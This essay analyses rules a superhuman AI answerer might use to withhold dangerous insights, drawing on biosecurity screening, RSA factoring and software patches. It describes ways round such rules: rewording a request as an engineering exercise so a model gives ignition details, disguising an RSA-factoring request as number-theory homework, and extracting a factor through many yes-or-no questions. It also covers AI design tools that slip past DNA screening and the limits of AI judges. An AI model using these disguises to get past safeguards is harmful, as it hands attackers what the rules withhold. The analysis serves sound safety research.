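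Designing a protein on a computer is one step in a longer physical process. A laboratory that wants a particular protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a company, and many companies first screen the order with software for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that free AI design software could produce variants of dangerous proteins that the screening programs did not reliably recognise. They described DNA synthesis as a "choke point", because a design on a computer cannot become a protein without it.

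Evading the screening program takes only computation, so in that sense the finding resembles a software flaw, but every later step is laboratory work. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made and tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins. Those with the right predicted shape did not necessarily keep their function. The group concluded that the design tools could not yet reliably preserve a protein's activity while hiding it from the screening software, and that finding out which designs worked took a lot of time, skill and money. The preprint limits this conclusion to tools in common use in early 2024, so newer tools may be more reliable.

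The defenders could repair their part quickly. Wittmann's group and its partners, including DNA companies, worked confidentially for ten months on updates to the screening programs. They delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the repairs. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) says they borrowed this procedure from software security. Jacob Beal, who worked on the updates, explained in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that people who could repeat the experiment within a few hours could be told, because they were already so close that there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

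The researchers did not publish all their data and code. They sorted the material into tiers by how dangerous it might be and gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. A scientist who wants access must state their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that can require confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this work, and the material can be released more widely once the risk has fallen.

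The paper states the general finding openly while the sequences and programs stay restricted, which comes close to the proposed rule in practice. This probably worked because companies had already installed a repair and because anyone who heard the general finding would still have needed a laboratory, neither of which would be true of a broken cipher. Restricting the data also did little harm to science, since only a few specialists needed it.

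### Comparing fields and steps

For each field, the table lists one insight or step that leaves a prepared reader little work to do and another that leaves a lot.

| Field | Little left to do | Much left to do | Main barrier to the harder step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptanalysis | Recovering a key for SpoC | Breaking ML-KEM with the quantum attack | Computation |
| Software security | Crashing a program after reading its patch | A campaign like Stuxnet | Facts about the target, engineering |
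| Machine learning | Reproducing a training idea in a small model | Training a leading model | Computation |
| Mechanical locks | Making a master key with one lock and its key | Doing so without that access | Facts about the target |
| Tax law | The backdoor Roth | A shelter that must survive a challenge | Facts about the taxpayer, and the courts |
| Trading | Following a published strategy | Still profiting after it spreads | Money, and rival investors |
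| Persuasion | Telling a chatbot to use more facts | Deep canvassing in person | Tacit skill |
| Nuclear weapons | None documented | Building a weapon | Materials, then skill and engineering |
| Laboratory biology | Finding published instructions | Completing the core tasks of the trial | Tacit skill, materials |
| Protein design | Producing a sequence on a computer | Making a protein that works | Materials, tacit skill |
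| Chemistry | Listing possible molecules | Producing one in quantity | Materials, tacit skill |

Executability seems to belong to particular insights and steps rather than to whole fields. If it belonged to whole fields, the easy column would be full for some fields and empty for the others, but only the nuclear row is empty. Cryptanalysis includes both an attack that takes two requests to a cipher and one that no machine could run. An insight about a metal object, such as a lock, can be nearly as executable as one about a cipher.

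The full column makes the fields look more alike than they are, however. In cryptanalysis, software and locks, the easy step can itself do damage, but in biology, protein design and chemistry it produces only text, and the harm would still require physical work. The field is therefore still a useful basis for a first guess about how much a principle reveals, especially where every known route requires a scarce material. The four barriers also leave out courts and competitors, either of which can make a correct method stop working, as the tax and trading rows show.

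The entries are judgements, and choosing different examples would change some of them. Nuclear weapons might have an easy and dangerous step that remains classified. A list of executable fields made in 2001 would probably have left out locks, because few people outside the trade knew that an idea from cryptanalysis applied to locks.

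## What a superhuman answerer could say in these fields

The field of a question gives only a first guess about whether a reply would be dangerous, so an answerer also needs a rule for the reply itself. The answerer could give only general principles, refuse a whole field, warn people without telling them why, give results but not methods, provide fixes without explanations, or answer fully but only for certain people. A good test for each rule is a hypothetical fast method for factoring RSA numbers on ordinary computers, based on an idea that fits in a sentence.

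### Principles without steps

OpenAI calls its version of this rule safe-completions. Its older models mostly judged the request and then either complied or refused, which made them easy to mislead. Yuan and colleagues report that its o3 model gave full technical details for remotely igniting a firework composition when the question looked like an engineering exercise, but refused when it was worded more bluntly. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a full answer to a harmless question, high-level guidance on a restricted subject, and a refusal with safer suggestions.

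In training, an automated grader gives each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

Suppose a detailed but dangerous reply has h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.09, while a vaguer but safe reply has h = 0.5 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.5. The model therefore learns to help as much as it can without lowering the safety score.

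This seems to work quite well on the questions people ask today. Human reviewers compared GPT-5's and o3's replies to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe and 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. The two models differ in more than their safety training, but the gain in helpfulness was about as large between two experimental models that differed only in that training.

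OpenAI restricts a reply if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Ideas can count against a reply, as can instructions, troubleshooting and sensitive data, so in theory the policy could cover a dangerous sentence. But it also allows high-level help, and Yuan and colleagues name cybersecurity as an area where a high-level answer can be safe. Their only detailed case study is in biology, where someone who understands a principle still has a lot of laboratory work to do.

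A grader that looks for steps, quantities and code would find none in the sentence about factoring, and would give it s = 1. The sentence would also be nearly the most helpful answer anyone could give a mathematician who asked how to factor, so h would be close to 1. Training would then reward this answer, which breaks RSA, more than any cautious one. A grader that recognised the attack would score it 0, but it would need to understand the sentence almost as well as the answerer does.

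The rule therefore protects people least in fields where the high-level answer is itself the method. An answerer that followed the rule strictly could still teach more general ideas, such as why mathematicians think factoring is hard.

### Leaving out a whole field

A company could avoid grading such sentences by training the answerer to refuse all cryptanalysis, and users would keep the rest of mathematics and science. But pure mathematics also supplies attacks, as Kani's theorem did for SIDH, and a user can ask for an attack without mentioning a cipher.

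For example, someone might ask which numbers below 5959, apart from 1 and 5958, have a square that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5959. This looks like homework in number theory. One answer is 1415, because

1415² − 1 = 2,002,224 = 336 × 5959.

The left side also equals 1414 × 1416, so 5959 divides that product. It divides neither number alone, so each must contain one of its prime factors. Euclid's method shows that 1414 shares the factor 101 with 5959 and 1416 shares the factor 59. Answering the same question about an RSA key would reveal the key's factors.

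A capable answerer would recognise this disguise, which appears in many textbooks. It might miss some others, and a new theorem can have uses that nobody has noticed yet.

Some commentators have wondered whether OpenAI already leaves cryptography out of the results it publishes. On 6 October 2026 the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results in number theory and other fields, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, called cryptography "conspicuous by its absence" from the list and suggested that a company whose AI could break important ciphers would have no reason to tell anyone. He compared this to British codebreakers in 1917, who disguised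 how they had obtained the Zimmermann telegram so that Germany would not learn they could read its code.

Birch cites no confirmation that OpenAI left cryptography out on purpose, so this is an inference. The 4,000 problems may have included little cryptography, or the model may have failed at it. OpenAI had also published a result on lattice cryptography in August, as one of its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It shows that finding the lattice point closest to a given point is hard in the worst case, even approximately. Cipher designers welcome such results, though this one does not prove any particular scheme secure. A ban on the whole field would have suppressed this result as well as the attacks.

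The Information reported in *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* that the October release worried some leading cryptographers even though it contained no cryptography. They were concerned that AI's progress in mathematics would continue. Later events gave this concern some support, since CIRG traced one set of attacks on structured lattices to OpenAI's disproof of a hypothesis about 3SAT puzzles.

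### A warning to replace the scheme

The answerer could tell everyone to stop using RSA and say nothing more. Governments and companies could then start replacing it, which will take them decades.

Advice can often be useful without revealing the insight behind an attack. Most of CIRG's recommendations after the lattice papers, such as combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, would have made sense to someone who had never heard of the attack. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography.

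A warning about a new weakness isn't much use unless it names the scheme, but rivals can then learn from the warning where to search. Bostrom pointed out that concealment is also a clue, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and work harder to find it.

A bare warning can also do harm by being vague. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information before Anthropic's release had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Mert Mumtaz, who runs an infrastructure company for the Solana blockchain, complained on the day of the release that the affair had "scared a bunch of people for no reason". After a few such episodes, people may ignore a warning that matters.

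People could act once they knew the details of the attack. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that after the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake learned that the attack exploited structured lattices, he said it vindicated plans to rely only on hash functions and invited other blockchains to skip lattice-based signatures. A warning that named both the broken scheme and a replacement could have much the same effect, though it would reveal one more clue. A zero-knowledge proof could make the warning believable, as Google's did for its circuits.

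If anyone can ask about any scheme, declining to answer only about the broken ones would also reveal which they are. An attacker could ask about all 191 schemes in CryptanalysisBench in an afternoon and list the refusals. To prevent this, the answerer would have to decline for every scheme, sound or broken, and then it would warn nobody. It could instead send its warnings to a scheme's designers and to standards bodies, and not answer the public's questions about particular schemes.

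### The factors of one number

An answerer could also use its secret method and share only the result. Factoring suits this unusually well because a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so every working method gives the same answer. Someone who learns that 5959 is 59 × 101 cannot tell whether the answerer used Fermat's search, trial division or something unknown. The colliding MD5 pairs published in 2004 revealed more about the method used, because a huge number of such pairs exist and the published ones showed traces of how they were found. With factoring, the main clues would be how fast the answerer replies and which numbers it cannot factor.

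Anyone can also check a factorization by multiplying the factors. Birch reports that in September 2026 AI coding agents helped people factor an 862-bit challenge number and, 16 days later, an 896-bit one. They used no new mathematics and adapted a known algorithm to run on many graphics processors, but nobody could have learned that from the factors alone.

The operator can ration results as well. An answerer that factors ten numbers a day exposes at most ten keys a day, and its operator can record who asked or stop the service. If the answerer released the algorithm, anyone could use it on any number of keys, and nobody could take it back.

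Few honest people need the answerer to factor RSA keys, because a key's owner already knows its factors. The answerer could therefore refuse to factor any number that appears in the public logs of web certificates. An attacker might try to disguise a key by multiplying it by a small number. If the key were 5959, for example, the attacker could submit 7 × 5959 = 41,713, which would not be in the logs but still has the key's factors, 59 and 101. The answerer can detect this by using Euclid's algorithm to check whether the number shares a factor with any key in the logs. This check does not work for keys that never appear in a public log, such as many used in private networks and devices.

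Rationing answers fails when a single answer is enough to cause the harm. Texas Instruments used a 512-bit RSA key to sign the operating system of its TI-83 Plus calculators. In 2009 a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, factored the key on a home computer in 73 days. After that, anyone could install altered software on any calculator of that model. The company sent legal notices to people who posted the factors, but copies were already circulating. Little depended on those calculators, but factoring a phone maker's signing key could do far more damage.

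Most mathematical results are harder to check than factors, because the statement alone doesn't provide a way to check it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, meaning that this part of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. It did not publish the 1,147-page proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Everyone else knows the result but not the method, so they cannot confirm it.

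Most of a theorem's value may also lie in its proof. *OpenAI’s mathematical breakthroughs roil the field* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that experts have argued AI could be revolutionary for mathematics only if it supplies the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* describes a similar complaint, that mathematicians may be unable to build on solutions if they do not know how the model reached them. A mathematician who wants to understand a problem loses almost everything when an answerer keeps its method secret, whereas an engineer who needs one number loses little.

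### A patch without an explanation

In software, the answerer could supply a repaired program without saying what was wrong with the old one. Users who install it get the repair's full protection, but others can often find the flaw by comparing the two versions.

Take a server that repeats a short message to show that it is still running. It follows two steps.

1. Read the message, and the length that the sender claims it has.
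2. Send back that many characters from memory, starting at the beginning of the message.

If someone sends the word "tree" and claims that it is 500 characters long, the server returns "tree" followed by the next 496 characters in its memory, which may include passwords. The repair is a single line between the two steps:

*If the claimed length is greater than the real length, ignore the message.*

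Anyone who reads this line knows what to send to a server whose code lacks it. The example is a simplified version of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. The internet company Cloudflare doubted that attackers could use the flaw to steal a server's private key, so it set up a vulnerable server and challenged people to try. At least two people obtained the key within a day.

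The answerer could try to hide the important line by rewriting the whole component, so that a comparison of the old and new versions shows thousands of differences, or by releasing many fixes together. OpenSSL's January 2026 release fixed twelve vulnerabilities at once, all found by the startup AISLE, and some had been there since 1998. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and an AI agent can examine the differences one by one. A complete rewrite also gives reviewers more to check and may introduce new flaws.

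In cryptography, repairs have sometimes stayed unexplained for longer. In 1993 the US government published a hash function now called SHA-0. Two years later the NSA replaced it with SHA-1, which differs only by a step that rotates some of the data by one bit. The agency said the change corrected a weakness but did not say what the weakness was. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on SHA-0 that the extra step blocks. The change had been public for three years and showed where the problem was, but finding the attack still took new ideas. The missing length check, by contrast, reveals both the location of the problem and the attack.

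People also have to trust a repair they do not understand. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that used constants the NSA had supplied without explaining how it chose them. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever picked the constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict the generator's output, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Someone who installs an unexplained patch from a superhuman answerer may be unable to tell whether it fixes a flaw, as SHA-1 did, or adds a backdoor, as that generator may have.

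### Full answers for vetted people

Anthropic and OpenAI both let some customers use abilities that they withhold from the public. Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos, the model behind the HAWK attack, according to The Tech Portal. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, gives security workers who verify their identity more help with work that could also be useful to an attacker.

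People admitted under this rule get the full benefit. A company that maintains a web server can ask for a working exploit, use it to test a repair, and learn why the flaw arose. The rule suits ordinary software flaws but not the factoring discovery, which every user of RSA would need to hear about.

The longer the list, the likelier a leak. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people leaks it is

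1 − 0.995ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 20 people, 63% for 200 and over 99% for 1,000. The 0.5% is made up, and real leaks are not independent, but any fixed rate leads to the same problem. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. A programme of that size can spread the benefits of AI widely, but it could not keep a factoring method secret.

If the list is shorter, someone has to decide who is on it. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit reports in his blog post *Getting Access* that a small group of theorists in the United States was said to be arranging preferred access to models and computing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He had also heard that the group had formed a committee to consider admitting people from other countries, though much of this is hearsay. He reports too that many participants at a recent physics workshop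 did not want to discuss their ideas in front of people connected to the labs, because they feared that someone with better models would exploit those ideas first.

In security, who is on the list also affects whose systems get repaired first. A government agency on the list might use an answer to break into other countries' systems as well as to protect its own.

### How much one bit can give away

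An operator might prefer a rule that doesn't require judging content, such as a limit on how much information leaves the system. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a version of this called a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose its answer from a short list. A choice between yes and no carries one bit of information, and a choice among 1,024 answers carries ten. Armstrong and O'Rorke worried that an oracle might use its answers to manipulate the people who read them, which is hard to do in a few bits. The same limit would stop an answerer from sending an algorithm in one reply, since even a program for Fermat's search takes about 1,000 bits.

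But even one-bit answers can give away a lot of information when there are several of them. Suppose the answerer replies only yes or no, and someone asks whether 5959 has a factor greater than 1 but less than a certain number.

- Below 40? No.
- Below 59? No.
- Below 68? Yes.
- Below 63? Yes.
- Below 61? Yes.
- Below 60? Yes.

Yes-or-no questions can reveal a factor of a large number. Each answer roughly halves the range of possible factors, so the number of questions grows only as fast as the number of bits in the factor. The smaller factor of a 2048-bit RSA key has at most 1,024 bits, so about 1,024 questions are enough to find it, and a program could ask them in minutes. A limit on the length of each reply is therefore useless without a limit on the number of replies.

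A single bit can also do a lot of harm. The number of bits in a message measures how many possibilities it rules out, not how people will act on it. For example, "Is there a fast way to factor RSA keys?" has a one-bit answer, and a believable yes could lead many laboratories to look for the method.

A long answer may be harmless. Levin's universal search is a complete program, and the quantum attack on structured lattices takes a whole research paper to describe, but nobody can break a real key with either. An operator who restricted answers by their length in bits would have blocked both and allowed a harmful "yes".

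### When no human can judge the answer

Most of these rules depend on someone deciding, before the answer goes out, whether a reader could use it to cause harm. A human expert can do that for Fermat's method, but there may be no expert who can do it for a superhuman answer.

Mathematicians already struggle to judge whether what AI systems write is even true. Researchers told reporters that checking OpenAI's October manuscripts could take people years, according to Tom's Hardware, and some found explanations that made no sense. Computer-checked proofs do not fully solve this problem. OpenAI released its proof on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a version in Lean, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. The Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still thinks the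 Lean version contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

Even a perfect check of this kind shows only that a theorem is true, not whether someone could turn it into an attack.

Before releasing an answer, the operator could give it to a separate AI system, along with some practice targets, and see whether that system can build a working attack. The result would depend heavily on the time allowed. Judging by CryptanalysisBench, Castryck and Decru's paper on SIDH would have seemed safe after a two-hour test but not after a 16-hour one. Any such test can also miss attacks that a stronger system would find.

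Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of judge in 2025. Their Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer, and would have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. An operator could screen answers the same way, but the judge would need to be about as capable as the answerer. People would need the judge because they could not estimate the harm themselves, so they would also have to take its estimates on trust.

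Even a perfect judge would fail to foresee some harms. When Kani published his theorem in 1997, the scheme it later helped to break did not exist. An honest estimate of the theorem's danger would have been close to zero then and for years afterward.

### Rediscovery by a rival system

If the operator withholds an answer, the protection lasts only until someone else finds it. People might take decades to reach a superhuman idea, or might never reach it, but a rival AI system could find it in days.

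AI systems with similar training can already reach the same result at almost the same time. According to Scientific American, two papers submitted on the same day in 2026 proved the same result in quantum cryptography, one by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai. Both papers credited the core ideas to OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Because the model was the same, the case shows how fast many users of one system can find the same thing, and is weaker evidence about rival companies.

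There is also some evidence about rivals. One of the ten results OpenAI announced in August was a proof by Astra, a model it had not yet released, that certain infinite structures called non-sofic groups exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a commentator who said that two models already on sale, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, had since proved the same thing in ordinary chat sessions. Mowshowitz thought people had not asked those models the right questions before. But by then everyone knew from the announcement which question to ask and that it had an answer. OpenAI put the cost of solving all ten problems at roughly $2,000, so a rival could afford to try many questions without being told which to ask.

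R, the time an opponent needs to work out an attack, therefore depends less on how hard the idea is for people than on how far the answerer is ahead of other systems. If that lead is six months, withholding a software flaw for the 90 days it takes to write a patch would work well, because no rival would find the flaw in time. Withholding a factoring method for six months would use up the whole lead and leave RSA as exposed as before, unless defenders had replaced it in the meantime. They would do that only if someone had warned them, and the warning would shorten the lead.
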